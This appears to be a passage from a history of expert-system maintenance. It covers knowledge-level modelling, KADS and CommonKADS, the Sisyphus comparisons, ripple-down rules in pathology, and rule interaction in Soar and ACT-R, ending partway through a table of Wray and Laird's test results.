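A proof that a rule base terminates lets a person predict that the run will end for every new case, but not what the result will be. A proof of confluence is more useful, because a reader can then work through a case in any convenient order and trust that the program will end with the same data. Someone who knew that the cabinet rules were not confluent would at least know to look for trouble in the order of the facts.

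People can also rerun a check after each edit, which helps with the fourth test of understanding, predicting the effect of a change. But they learn only whether the edit broke a property they chose to check.

Some proofs also show why the property holds. In a small triggering graph, for example, a reader can follow the arrows and see that they never form a loop. A solver's proof, however, may run to millions of steps that nobody reads. A maintainer who relies on it knows that two rules can't conflict but may not know which condition prevents it. If a new product makes that condition obsolete, the next check will report the conflict, but the maintainer will still have to work out how to repair it.

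The hardest part may be deciding what to prove. In the first example, the run of the cabinet order with Vent-slot finishes, every module has power and no slot is left open, so a checker could confirm all three properties. To catch the fault, someone would also have had to check that the program never adds a cabinet when the existing slots would have been enough.

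## Modelling knowledge above the level of rules (1982–2000)

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) argued that people could describe any intelligent system by what it is for, without mentioning its rules. For example, they could say that a configuration program should never add a cabinet when the existing slots are enough. Newell made the argument in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and it became widely known as a journal article in 1982. Researchers at the time disagreed deeply about how to represent knowledge, and one respondent to a survey of the field called standard practice "the scandal of AI".

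### What a system knows and how a program stores it

Engineers already described computers at several levels. A circuit designer thinks about currents, a logic designer about gates and a programmer about instructions, and each can do most of their work without knowing the level below. Newell added a knowledge level above the program, where an observer describes a system only by its goals, available actions and knowledge. The observer then predicts its behaviour with the principle of rationality: if the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action.

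In the invented cabinet order, the program knows that the module needs power, that a power supply needs a slot and that two slots are empty. Its goal is a working computer without unnecessary parts, so it should put the supply in an empty slot. Anyone can predict this without reading a rule, which would satisfy the third test of understanding, predicting a new case. But the prediction holds only if the program uses everything it knows. With Vent-slot in the rule base, the program had all the relevant facts and still covered both slots. A maintainer can learn what the program should do from a knowledge-level description, but someone still has to check whether the rules do it.

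### Separating facts from strategy

Clancey had found that MYCIN's rules mixed facts and strategy in one notation. Many researchers came to see this mixture as the general reason rule bases were hard to understand. Clancey later wrote that better explanation and maintenance depended on describing the content of a knowledge base, and only secondarily on new notations.

Clancey's *Heuristic Classification* (1985) described a pattern he found in many expert systems. The program first generalises from the data, then makes a heuristic, or rule-of-thumb, link to a broad class of solutions, then narrows that class down. In MYCIN, for example, a low white blood cell count means the patient has weak defences against infection. Such patients often have infections with gram-negative bacteria, and *E. coli* is one of these. Only the link from weak defences to gram-negative bacteria is a heuristic. The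 other steps follow from definitions and from the way doctors classify diseases.

Clancey also reworked 176 MYCIN rules by moving the strategy out of them. Menzies (1998) reports in *Evaluation Issues for Problem Solving Methods* that 80% of the rules in the new version had only one condition. This suggests that much of the old rules' length came from strategy, though Menzies points out that nobody else had reported a similar result.

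Chandrasekaran, at Ohio State University, proposed six generic tasks, such as classifying a case within a hierarchy. Each had its own vocabulary, so a developer building a classifier wrote about hypotheses and the evidence for them.

McDermott, who had built XCON, went further with role-limiting methods. A tool of this kind has a built-in problem-solving method and prompts the expert only for the kinds of knowledge that method uses. Birmingham and Klinker (1993) describe six such tools in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*. One of them, MOLE, prompted the expert for complaints, possible explanations of each complaint, and information that would distinguish between the explanations. Developers used it for diagnosing faults in car engines, a steel-rolling mill and a power plant.

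Another tool, SALT, built systems that propose one part of a design at a time and revise it if it breaks a constraint. *TAQL* (Yost, 1992) prints a form in which an expert specified that an elevator with two-speed doors must have a door space of at least 6.5 inches. SALT turned such forms into 2,130 of the 3,062 rules in the finished elevator program. The expert never had to write a condition to make one rule wait for another. The form also had a line for the constraint's justification, which reads "NONE" in the printed example.

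These tools worked only for a narrow range of tasks. When a task did not quite fit the built-in method, a programmer had to add code by hand, and that code fell outside the method's roles. Yost reports that nobody had built such a tool for XCON's task, despite serious efforts. His alternative, TAQL, used a much more general method and outperformed SALT and another of the six tools in his experiments, but its users needed programming skills.

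### KADS and CommonKADS

The University of Amsterdam and companies from Britain, France and West Germany developed KADS in the 1980s, with European funding. Developers using KADS could choose and adapt a method for each project instead of having to use the one built into a tool. They first modelled the expertise in a form that people could read and discuss, then decided how to program it.

A KADS model had four layers. The domain layer held facts about the subject, and the inference layer held the basic reasoning steps that used those facts. The task layer put the steps in order, and the strategic layer covered how to choose or change the plan. CommonKADS, which followed in the 1990s, replaced the strategic layer with an explicit choice of problem-solving method. It also placed this knowledge model alongside five others, covering the organisation, its tasks, the people and systems that carry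 them out, the communication between them, and the software design.

Schreiber and Wielinga, two of the developers of CommonKADS, divide the work on a knowledge model into three stages. In identification, the knowledge engineer studies the source material and looks for existing models to reuse. In specification, the engineer writes the model, usually starting from a template for the type of task, such as diagnosis. In refinement, the engineer adds the remaining facts and tests the model on example cases. Schreiber and Wielinga warn that there is no single correct model, so two competent engineers may produce different ones for the same task.

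### A dark lamp in three layers

An invented problem shows what the layers contain. A reading lamp won't light. It is on the same circuit as a radio, and a hall light is on a different one.

The domain layer lists three causes, with the most common first:

- A failed bulb makes the lamp dark.
- A tripped breaker makes the lamp dark and the radio silent.
- A power cut makes the lamp dark, the radio silent and the hall light dark.

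The inference layer has five steps, adapted from the usual CommonKADS template for diagnosis. They refer to roles such as "complaint" and "hypothesis", and never to lamps:

- *Cover*: find every cause that could produce the complaint. These are the hypotheses.
- *Select*: pick the most common remaining hypothesis.
- *Specify*: choose the observation on which this hypothesis disagrees with the most others.
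- *Obtain*: ask the user for the finding.
- *Verify*: check whether a hypothesis agrees with the finding, assuming that there is only one fault and that everything it doesn't affect works normally.

In the task layer, the program covers the complaint once, listing the hypotheses that could explain it. It then selects a hypothesis, specifies an observation that would test it, obtains the finding, and verifies every remaining hypothesis against that finding, dropping those it contradicts. It repeats these steps, from selecting a hypothesis onward, until one hypothesis is left or no further observation would distinguish between those that remain.

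| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cover "the lamp is dark" | Failed bulb, tripped breaker, power cut |
| Select and specify | Consider the failed bulb; check the radio |
| Obtain | The radio is silent |
| Verify | Drop the failed bulb |
| Select and specify | Consider the tripped breaker; check the hall light |
| Obtain | The hall light works |
| Verify | Drop the power cut; report a tripped breaker |

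### The same knowledge as flat rules

Five production rules ask the same questions and reach the same answers:

1. If the lamp is dark and the radio is unchecked, then ask about the radio.
2. If the lamp is dark and the radio plays, then the bulb has failed.
3. If the lamp is dark, the radio is silent and the hall light is unchecked, then ask about the hall light.
4. If the lamp is dark, the radio is silent and the hall light works, then the breaker has tripped.
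5. If the lamp is dark, the radio is silent and the hall light is dark, then there is a power cut.

These rules are shorter than the layered model and at least as easy to read, but they mix purposes as MYCIN's rules did. In rule 4, the dark lamp is the complaint, the silent radio rules out the bulb, and the working hall light rules out a power cut. None of the rules includes the reason, which is that the lamp and radio share a circuit.

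Suppose someone wants to add another cause, an unplugged lamp. In the layered model, this takes one new fact, that an unplugged lamp is dark and its plug is out of the socket. If the radio plays, the program will rule out the breaker and the power cut, find that the two remaining hypotheses differ on whether the lamp is plugged in, and ask about the plug. In the flat version, rule 2 is now wrong, because a playing radio no longer proves that the bulb has failed. The maintainer has to add a condition to rule 2 and write two new rules, one to ask about the plug and one to draw the new conclusion.

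The clearest improvement is therefore on the fourth test, predicting the effect of a change, as long as the change only adds facts that suit the method. The effect of changing the method itself is harder to predict. For example, allowing for two faults at once would mean rewriting the verify step, which could affect every diagnosis.

Traces also improve, because they can show that the question about the radio serves to separate a failed bulb from the other causes. On the first test, reading a rule, a reader can more easily see what each statement is for, but can't tell from the fact about the breaker what the program will do with it.

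Readers' ability to predict what the program will do with a new case improves least. They can be sure that whatever it reports will fit all the findings. But with 300 causes that share many effects, they would have to run the method to learn which questions it would ask and which cause it would report.

### Recording why a rule exists

A layered model may also stop matching the program if maintainers edit the code without updating the model. In 1985 Neches, Swartout and Moore, of the University of Southern California, proposed a way to prevent this. Developers would write facts about the domain and general problem-solving principles, and an automatic program writer would combine them into the working system. The program writer would also record each design decision, and the system could use this record to justify its behaviour.

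Swartout had already tried a simpler version on a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug. Too much digitalis can dangerously disturb the heartbeat, and high blood calcium makes this more likely. One of the general principles was to reduce a drug's dose when a patient has a condition that adds to its dangers. From these facts and this principle, the program writer produced an instruction to lower the dose if calcium is high. When a doctor asked why, the system could give the causal reason, whereas MYCIN could only have printed the rule.

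This approach could have supplied the reason missing from MYCIN's tetracycline rule. It would also help maintainers, who could correct a fact and regenerate the program. But somebody has to formalise the reason for every rule before the program writer can use it, and the physicians Clancey's team questioned often couldn't give a reason.

Other researchers recorded the arguments between designers. Menzies describes REMAP, which linked design discussions to the constraints that resulted from them. If a developer changed position on an argument, colleagues could look up which constraints the change affected.

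### The Sisyphus exercises

The modelling community compared its methods on shared problems, in a series called Sisyphus that began in 1990. In Sisyphus I the task was to allocate rooms to the members of a research group, and in Sisyphus II to design an elevator, using data from the program built with SALT. Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, say that these exercises helped researchers to agree on vocabulary and tighten their methods, but did not evaluate those methods. Each exercise produced about half a dozen papers. The organisers appointed no referees and set no common measure of effort, and every system passed the few test cases provided.

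Only one Sisyphus II team, Zdrahal and Motta, reported running its system repeatedly on different inputs. They tried 25 permitted combinations of elevator speed and capacity, and the system failed to find a design for 13. They blamed the prescribed method, which repaired each broken constraint as it arose and so could miss designs that looked unpromising at first. Menzies infers that the other systems should have failed too if they followed the specification. The method takes a sentence or two to describe, and specialists in such methods had studied it closely, yet no other team reported that it would fail on so many ordinary orders.

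The organisers designed Sisyphus III, an exercise in classifying igneous rocks, as a proper comparison. They released the material in stages, put a notional price on it, asked the teams to keep records of their work and planned for a referee to test the finished systems. The measures included how easily a system could be extended and whether people could trace its behaviour back to the original interviews. Fewer teams took part than in either earlier exercise, and most of them kept no records. Shadbolt and colleagues suggest that funders wouldn't pay for the work and that teams had much to lose from a poor public result. Sisyphus III therefore never provided a comparison that could test the modellers' claims about maintenance.

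### Do supplied models help?

In a controlled experiment published in 1995, Corbridge, Major and Shadbolt gave experienced knowledge engineers three hours to build a knowledge base from two transcripts about respiratory disease. The transcripts recorded a doctor's interviews with patients and the doctor's later comments. Of the 55 engineers who agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work.

One group received a detailed model of diagnosis, based on how doctors in the field actually worked. Another received a general model that only divided knowledge into strategy, tasks and domain facts, much like the layers of KADS. The rest received no model. The researchers compared each result with a list of 20 disorders and a scoring sheet of knowledge fragments.

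| Model supplied | Engineers | Disorders identified | Fragments extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 75% | 41% |
| Detailed model of diagnosis | 9 | 55% | 34% |
| General model | 9 | 50% | 28% |

The engineers without a model did best, by a statistically significant margin. Menzies adds that the two groups with models did not differ significantly, so years of work on the detailed model had produced no measurable benefit.

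Shadbolt and colleagues, themselves leading modellers, called the result "extremely inconvenient" and urged others to repeat the experiment. They offered several explanations. An unfamiliar model might slow people down at first and help them later. The group with the general model included fewer people currently active in the field. The models might have been confusing, although most participants said they understood them. Engineers also normally use a model to decide what to ask an expert, but in this experiment the interviews were already over. Finally, models might not help, at least in some settings.

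Nearly half of the volunteers returned nothing usable, and the rest may not have been typical of their groups, which is another reason for caution. More importantly, the researchers measured how much knowledge people extracted in an afternoon, whereas the main argument for layers is that they make a knowledge base easier to explain and change years later. An engineer might reasonably accept extracting less at first in return for that, but the experiment couldn't show whether the benefit exists.

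### Do the models need maintenance too?

Menzies objected that modelling moves part of the maintenance problem elsewhere. If a second body of knowledge guides the maintenance of the first and is itself complex or open to dispute, people will have to maintain it too, perhaps with the help of a third. To avoid this, modellers would have to show that each level is smaller or less subjective than the one below, and Menzies found almost no demonstrations of this.

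The methods had also multiplied. Chandrasekaran had six tasks, KADS followed with about 20 models, and later approaches such as CommonKADS offered orders of magnitude more, according to Shadbolt and colleagues. Menzies counted eight models of diagnosis alone. A maintainer who knew one of them might have to rework a system built on another before they could maintain it.

Nor does a high-level statement make errors obvious. Menzies gives a one-line model of population growth, in which N is the population, C is the largest population that the environment can support, and r is the growth rate, which is negative in a hostile environment:

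dN/dt = rN(1 − N/C)

The equation looks right and many people learn it at school, but it fails when a hostile environment (r = −0.1) holds a population of 200, twice what it can support (C = 100). Growth is then −0.1 × 200 × (1 − 2), or +20, so the population rises when it should collapse. Menzies also cites a 1977 experiment in which 59 experienced professionals looked for 15 errors in a 63-line program and found five on average.

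Some modellers replied that their methods helped them cope with change, because the same fact can play different roles in different methods. Menzies only partly agreed, because the method itself usually stayed fixed. Others made the method easier to change. *Explicit Representations of Problem-Solving Strategies to Support Knowledge Acquisition* describes EXPECT, which stored its problem-solving knowledge explicitly and determined from the current knowledge base what information was still missing. In a study with four people, maintenance was easier with a version of EXPECT that guided them through related changes.

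The modellers' most impressive figures concern reuse. With a toolkit of 13 reusable components, developers built nine business applications in 1 to 17 days each, compared with 63 to 250 days without it. In another project, up to 88% of the components in a new application came from earlier ones. Menzies notes that software engineers had reported 70–80% reuse in FORTRAN without problem-solving methods, so these gains may not have depended on them. The figures also cover only the building of systems, not how people coped with them later.

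The lamp example gives some reason to think that upkeep needn't keep multiplying, because the same five inference steps would work for 300 causes as well as for three. This holds only if the method stays stable while the facts change. The modellers argued plausibly that it would, but they had little data, and Compton's group in Sydney was meanwhile maintaining large rule bases without any such model.

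### What survived

Full CommonKADS was cumbersome for small projects, and Kingston's doctoral thesis (2007), which extends the method, suggests a "pragmatic" KADS for them. The domain layer has lasted better than the libraries of methods. Protégé, a widely used editor for ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a subject and how they relate), grew out of OPAL, a tool that doctors used to enter cancer treatments for ONCOCIN. Protégé's developers once combined it with reusable problem-solving methods, but people now use it mainly to describe domains.

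The separation of facts from the order of work also survives in business software, where analysts often draw the steps of a process in one diagram and keep the decision rules in separate tables. Recorded rationale survives in a weaker form, as the short decision records that many software teams keep beside their code, each with a choice and the reasons for it. People write these by hand and the program runs without them, so they can go out of date, which Neches, Swartout and Moore had hoped to prevent.

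## Ripple-down rules and maintenance without an overall view (1988 to now)

Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney doubted that anyone could finish a model of expertise, however carefully they wrote it. Their doubts came from GARVAN-ES1, a program at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research that added comments to thyroid test results to help family doctors interpret them. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) lists it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989 and always found more changes to make.

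### A rule base that never settled

Menzies (1996) reports in *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* that the developers of GARVAN-ES1 kept finding major errors to fix and significant additions to make, even though the laboratory equipment whose results the system interpreted stayed the same throughout the project. Rules that began as simple, separate pieces of knowledge became complicated and confusing. Menzies reproduces one such rule, which the team had maintained for three years.

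Suppose, for example, that a rule begins as "if TSH is high, then the thyroid may be underactive". (TSH is a hormone that usually rises when the thyroid produces too little of its own hormones.) The comment misleads doctors whose patients already take thyroxine, a replacement hormone, so someone adds "and the patient does not take thyroxine". TSH can also be high for a while after a severe illness, so someone else adds "and the patient is not recovering from a severe illness". Both additions are correct, but they make the rule longer, and each author has to work out whether any other rule relied on the old version.

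Menzies plots the size of GARVAN-ES1 over time. A straight line and a slowly flattening curve both fit the growth, and the curve would mean the rule base was approaching a final state. The program went out of use before anyone could tell which was right. The sponsors of its successor, PEIRS, budgeted permanently for maintenance because they expected an expert to review its output and change some rules every day.

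### Justifications that depend on context

Compton and Jansen blamed the difficulty on how experts respond when asked for a rule. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the context. A pathologist might point to the high TSH when explaining why a thyroid result isn't normal, but to the thyroxine when explaining why the same patient needs a larger dose and not a new diagnosis. Both answers are good in context, but problems arise when a knowledge engineer turns one of them into a general rule.

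Menzies cites a study by Shaw in which geologists built knowledge bases on the same subject and reviewed them twelve weeks later. One geologist understood only about three-fifths of her own earlier work. She understood 31% of a colleague's knowledge base and agreed with 8% of it. This fits Compton's view, though she may have forgotten some of her reasoning.

The method that Compton and Jansen proposed requires only that experts be better at explaining why two particular cases differ than at stating rules that hold everywhere. It doesn't depend on the word "never," which is a strong claim.

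### How a correction works

The method is called ripple-down rules. In its original form, which gives one conclusion per case, a correction has four steps:

1. The program gives its conclusion for a real case, and an expert decides that it is wrong.
2. The expert enters the right conclusion and picks features that distinguish this case from the one stored with the rule that gave the wrong answer.
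3. The program checks that the stored case doesn't match the new rule. If it does, the expert has to add another condition.
4. The program attaches the new rule as an exception to the old one and stores the new case with it. Such a stored case is called a cornerstone case.

The expert doesn't choose where the rule goes, and in the pure form of the method nobody edits or deletes a rule. The check in step 3 resembles the regression tests that programmers, including those who now write laws as code, rerun after an edit.

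The thyroid rule can be built this way with three corrections. The program starts with a default, rule 0, which makes no comment.

| Case | Program's comment | Expert's comment | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: aged 52, TSH high | None | The thyroid may be underactive | Rule 1, an exception to rule 0: if TSH is high |
| B: aged 60, TSH high, takes thyroxine | The thyroid may be underactive | The thyroxine dose may be too low | Rule 2, an exception to rule 1: if the patient takes thyroxine |
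| C: aged 70, TSH high, recovering from a severe illness | The thyroid may be underactive | Repeat the test after recovery | Rule 3, an exception to rule 1 that the program tries only if rule 2 fails: if the patient is recovering from a severe illness |

For case C, the expert couldn't use "TSH is high" as the only condition of rule 3, because case A also matches it and would lose its correct comment. Case B needs no check, since rule 2 applies to it before the program reaches rule 3. Rule 1 still has its original single condition, and the two qualifications that would have lengthened it are separate rules.

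### PEIRS and its commercial successors

PEIRS added comments to chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton and Byeong Kang's 2021 book *Ripple-Down Rules*, says that a doctor training in the specialty built the rule base. About 200 rules were ready before the system went into use, and the doctor added the rest while it was running. Of the some 500 reports the laboratory issued each day, it added comments to about 100, and a pathologist checked the comments.

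The appendix puts the final size at about 2,000 rules. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues put it at about 2,400 in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, with each rule taking around three minutes to add. At that rate, even 2,400 rules would take only about 120 hours. The system went out of use because a new hospital information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

Members of the PEIRS group and others then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. When the appendix was written, customers had built more than 800 rule bases, which handled over 28 million patient reports a year. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, gives totals for seven rule bases at a large private practice.

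| Rule base | Rules | Time spent adding rules | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEIRS | 2,000–2,400 | About 3 minutes per rule | *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*; Compton and colleagues |
| Seven at one private practice | 16,558 in total | 77 seconds per rule | UNSW |
| One followed for eight years | 3,000 | 28 hours in the first year, about 10 or less in later years | *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* |
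| The largest in use | About 16,000 | – | *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* |

In most rule bases, adding a rule takes longer as the base grows. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues) reports no such slowdown in the company's logs. Experts kept adding rules quickly for years, whatever the size or age of the rule base. The company's pathologists need a few days' training, whereas XCON's maintainers needed about a year. However, XCON's task was much harder because each part of a configuration affected the others.

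Most of these figures come from the method's inventor, Compton, who has a small shareholding in the company that sells it, or from the company itself. The recorded minute or two for adding a rule also covers little more than selecting the unusual features of a case on a screen, because the pathologist has already noticed them by then. It leaves out the time spent reviewing reports and the work of connecting the program to a laboratory's computers, which is a major issue according to the appendix. Customers' behaviour is somewhat more independent evidence. Richards reports that laboratories kept adding to their rule bases even after the company began charging for each use.

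The method has spread mainly through people who already knew it. According to the appendix, all but one of the industrial applications its authors know of involved a key person who had worked with ripple-down rules before.

### Why a local change can be safe

Compton argues that people can maintain a rule base safely without understanding the whole of it. The structure of the original version supports this, because a new exception can change the answer only for cases that previously got their answer from the rule it corrects. This is true of every possible case, including those nobody has stored. The expert who added rule 3 could be sure that no comment would change for a patient on thyroxine, and would have been just as sure with 2,000 other rules in the system.

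This comes close to passing the fourth test of understanding, predicting the effect of a change. The expert knows which cases the change could affect and that the stored case will keep its answer, but not whether every other case that matches the new rule should get the new answer.

The method achieves this by giving up the repeated cycle of matching and firing, so a case passes through the tree only once. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, say that stored cases are easy to keep on the same path because there is no cycle. They argue that classification never needs a cycle, but that tasks like configuration seem to, because parts of the solution depend on each other, as the covers and the power supply did in the invented cabinet.

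Compton's group later tried the method on a configuration task, which was to choose equipment and conditions for ion chromatography, a technique for separating the charged components of a solution. They reported surprisingly good results. Their idea was to have experts add more domain knowledge instead of using a more powerful problem-solving method. This was a research trial, so it is much weaker evidence than the years of routine use in pathology.

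The other tests give mixed results. Rule 3 contains only the advice that a patient recovering from a severe illness should repeat the test. To read it correctly, a person also has to know from the rules above it that TSH is high and that the patient doesn't take thyroxine. A trace is easy to follow because it is a single path and each rule comes with the case that prompted it. A maintainer can therefore see what the author was looking at, which MYCIN's rules never showed, but still has to supply the medical reason.

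Richards describes an interactive version of ripple-down rules that asked the user for missing data. Any small change to a case could send it down a different path, and unpublished simulations gave poor results. Richards suggests that users would find it very difficult to anticipate how the path would change.

### The cost in repetition

Suppose a patient with high TSH takes thyroxine and is recovering from a severe illness. Rule 2 produces the comment that the dose may be too low. Rule 3 already contains the right comment, but the program never tries rule 3 for this patient, so the expert has to write the same condition and comment again as an exception to rule 2.

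A later version, which allows several conclusions per case, reduces this repetition. It tries every exception to a matching rule, so this patient would get the comments from both rule 2 and rule 3. The expert could then add an exception that stops the comment about the dose. But a new rule can affect many more of the stored cases than before. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues report that experts had to look at only two or three stored cases to make a new rule specific enough to exclude the rest, even when as many as 600 could reach it.

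Richards illustrates the problem with five rules that each identify an animal. If the program must also report whether the animal is a mammal or an amphibian, the original version needs five more rules, each overriding an old one. The later version gives both answers with eight rules in total. It can need the same correction in several places, but commercial versions make the extra corrections automatically.

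Repetition may not make the rule base much larger. In simulations, rule bases built by correcting errors in random order were at least as compact and accurate as those that a machine-learning program produced. But the "experts" in such simulations were programs built by machine learning from data on the same subject, without a human expert's lapses or changes of mind.

Changes in general policy are a more serious problem. The method makes it safe to correct one case, but it provides no single place to change a policy that affects many rules. If a laboratory decides that patients recovering from an illness should wait longer before repeating a test, someone has to find every rule that gives the old advice.

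Nested ripple-down rules, a version Richards describes, let developers define a concept once and use it in many rules. This reduces repetition but makes rules depend on each other again. Changing one concept can change others, and the version's developers found it harder to keep the whole rule base consistent. Compton, Preston and colleagues judged that the difficulty of managing shared concepts outweighed their advantages. The choice of concepts matters even without sharing. According to UNSW's slides, unsuitable concepts make the rules take much longer to write and the tree much larger.

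### Cases that nobody has seen

The check ensures that a rule separates the stored cases, but not that it does so for the right reason. When the expert corrected case C, the condition "the patient is over 65" would also have passed, because case A was only 52. The program would then have recommended repeating the test after recovery for every patient over 65 with high TSH who was not taking thyroxine, even those who had not been ill.

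An expert would normally notice the mistake when the next such patient came along, but that requires someone to read the comments. According to the appendix, the company's customers issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without human validation. The slides give an error rate of 0.2% for the private practice, with a question mark after the word "error". It's unclear exactly what the figure means, but logs of corrections can't include errors that nobody noticed.

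Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make the program warn people about unusual cases. For each path through the rules, it recorded the values it had seen so far and warned if a new case had a value outside them. When researchers rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the program warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, on chess endgames, tic-tac-toe and thyroid data, it caught many errors but not all. The program considers each value separately, so if a path has already handled some men and some pregnant patients, it gives no warning about a pregnant man.

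Hand-written rules can also work better than the alternatives on unfamiliar cases. IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses from across India. The researchers suggest in the appendix that the rules did better because they reflected an understanding of what an address should be, which is an advantage of having a person choose the conditions.

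In *Generalising Symbolic Knowledge in Online Classification and Prediction*, Dazeley and Kang object that ripple-down rules treat context as static. The context of a correction is the path that led to the error, and that path stays in the tree even after the circumstances that justified it have changed. The expert can add more exceptions, but only after the old path has produced a wrong answer.

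### Correcting systems that nobody can read

The same method can correct a program that isn't made of rules. *Paul Compton's home page* describes a "wrapper", in which another system supplies the default answer and experts add ripple-down rules for the cases it gets wrong. Compton and others used this to improve the detection of duplicate invoices in 2009 and, in work published in 2023, a machine-learning model of credit risk where it had too few training examples. Experts can read the corrections and see which cases prompted them without knowing how the underlying model reaches its answers.

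## Large models in Soar and ACT-R (1990s to now)

Ripple-down rules are safe to extend partly because each case passes through them only once. Soar and ACT-R instead rely on the repeated cycle of matching and firing rules that Compton's group gave up. Both are cognitive architectures, which means each has a fixed set of memories and processes that its designers chose as a theory of how the human mind works. Developers add knowledge of a particular task, mostly as production rules. Allen Newell helped create Soar, and the psychologist John Anderson led the work on ACT-R. Researchers have used both to simulate air traffic controllers and fighters in urban combat training.

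### Many rules at once, or one at a time

In Soar, all matching rules fire together. The system chooses among operators, which are possible actions such as turning an aircraft. Some rules propose operators, others rank them, and Soar selects one. If it can't carry out that operator in one step, it opens a subtask in which further rules propose smaller operators.

These preferences make part of conflict resolution readable. Jones, Lebiere and Crossman, in *Comparing Modeling Idioms in ACT-R and Soar*, describe an agent that may be both hungry and thirsty. One rule proposes eating, a second proposes drinking, and a third prefers eating to drinking. A developer who wants the agent to drink first can edit only the third rule. In XCON, by contrast, the order of two power-supply rules depended on how many facts each one matched and was not written in any rule.

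Rules that fire together can also interfere with each other in a new way. Soar drops an operator as soon as the conditions for it no longer hold. If several rules each carry out part of an operator and one of them changes those conditions, Soar may drop the operator before the slower rules have finished, even though every rule is correct. Developers avoid such races by splitting the operator into smaller ones, which Soar has to perform one after another.

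ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, and a rule can use only one item retrieved from long-term memory. When several rules or memories could be used, ACT-R chooses by numerical scores that can change with experience. These scores can matter as much as the wording of the rules. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples, a rule searches memory for a record that the agent is hungry. If there is no such record, but the developer has entered a figure for how similar "hungry" is to "thirsty", ACT-R can return a record of thirst, even though the rule doesn't mention thirst.

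In another example, an agent has to print every message it has received. A single Soar rule can do this because it fires for all the messages at once. ACT-R has to retrieve the messages one at a time, and retrieving a message raises its score, so the program tends to retrieve the same one again. Someone who had read every rule could easily fail to predict this repetition.

### A count that goes out of date

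The best-documented case of rule interaction in Soar comes from TacAir-Soar, whose agents flew military aircraft in a real-time simulation. The agents' knowledge covered more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten deep (Wray and Laird, 2003, *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*). To intercept an enemy aircraft, for example, an agent had to get closer to it, which required turning to a particular heading.

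An intercepting agent chose one of three tactics:

- *Scare*: if its orders rule out deadly force, then try to frighten the enemy away.
- *Offensive attack*: if its orders allow deadly force and the enemy does not outnumber the friendly side, then attack.
- *Defensive attack*: if its orders allow deadly force and the enemy outnumbers the friendly side, then fight defensively.

Suppose two friendly aircraft meet three enemy aircraft, and their orders allow deadly force. The agent counts both sides and selects a defensive attack. One enemy aircraft then flees. With two aircraft on each side, the agent's rules call for an offensive attack, but the stored count of enemy aircraft is still three, so the agent keeps fighting defensively. Its partners may meanwhile assume it has switched and act accordingly.

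Soar can withdraw many conclusions automatically when the facts behind them change. It couldn't do this for the aircraft count because the agent had to examine the aircraft one at a time, skip any that were not combatants, and keep a running total. The agent therefore stored the count as a fact that stayed in working memory until a rule removed it. Relying on stored facts was safer in XCON because an order didn't change while the program was working on it.

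The fault in this example is that no rule removes the count. All the rules are correct as written, and a checker that looked for contradictory pairs would find none. A trace shows the fault only if an aircraft leaves at the wrong moment.

### Why another rule is a poor repair

A developer could write a rule that deletes the count when an enemy flees, but the count also becomes wrong when another aircraft arrives or when one turns out to be civilian, and each case needs its own condition. Wray and Laird explain that, in general, developers have to specify when the agent should store such a fact and every circumstance in which it should remove it.

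Those circumstances may arise at any level above the subtask that stored the fact. Whoever writes the counting rules therefore has to foresee how changes in the mission, the intercept or the choice of tactic could affect the count. Developers divide a task into subtasks largely so that they don't have to know this.

Wray and Laird concluded from experience with TacAir-Soar and similar agents that writing such rules took a lot of time and that developers often couldn't list every circumstance. When developers missed one, the agents failed in "difficult-to-understand, difficult-to-duplicate ways".

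### Dynamic Hierarchical Justification

Wray and Laird wanted the architecture to remove outdated facts so that developers would not have to. Soar researchers first tried recording the reasons for each stored fact separately. In a flight simulator, this at least doubled the running time, and the records kept growing, so the researchers abandoned the method.

The method that worked, Dynamic Hierarchical Justification, treats each subtask as a unit. Soar already kept a list of the facts that had caused a subtask to start, and ended the subtask if any of them changed. But the list stayed fixed after that, so it left out anything that the subtask came to rely on later. The new method keeps the list up to date:

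1. When a rule in a subtask stores a fact, Soar works out which facts from higher levels that rule relied on, directly or through other conclusions.
2. It adds those higher-level facts to the subtask's list.
3. If anything on the list changes, it deletes the subtask and everything stored there.
4. If the work still needs doing, the rules start the subtask again.

In the air battle, Soar adds the facts about each aircraft to the list as the agent counts it. When one enemy flees, Soar deletes the whole counting subtask, and the agent counts again from the beginning and attacks because of the new total. Recounting the aircraft that stayed is redundant, but it takes less work than tracking the reasons for every fact.

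Developers using this method still need some foresight. If an agent has to remember something after circumstances change, such as where it last saw an enemy, it must store that at the top level. Soar never deletes facts there automatically, so developers have to write rules to remove them. They also have to plan for interruptions, which Wray and Laird compare to a cook who should turn off the stove before taking a hurt child to hospital.

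### What changed in the test

Converting TacAir-Soar would have taken many months, so Wray and Laird tested the method on a teaching and research version with about a tenth as many rules and the same tactics. Two agents, a lead and a wing that followed it, flew a ten-minute patrol and intercepted one enemy. The researchers ran this scenario about 50 times for each agent and version.

| Measure | Older Soar | With the new method |
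|---|---|---|
| Rules | 591 | 539 |
| Average rule firings, lead | 2,438 | 2,064 |
| Average rule firings, wing | 16,540 | 6,321 |
| Average time to launch a missile once the enemy was in range | 0.268 s | 0.945 s |

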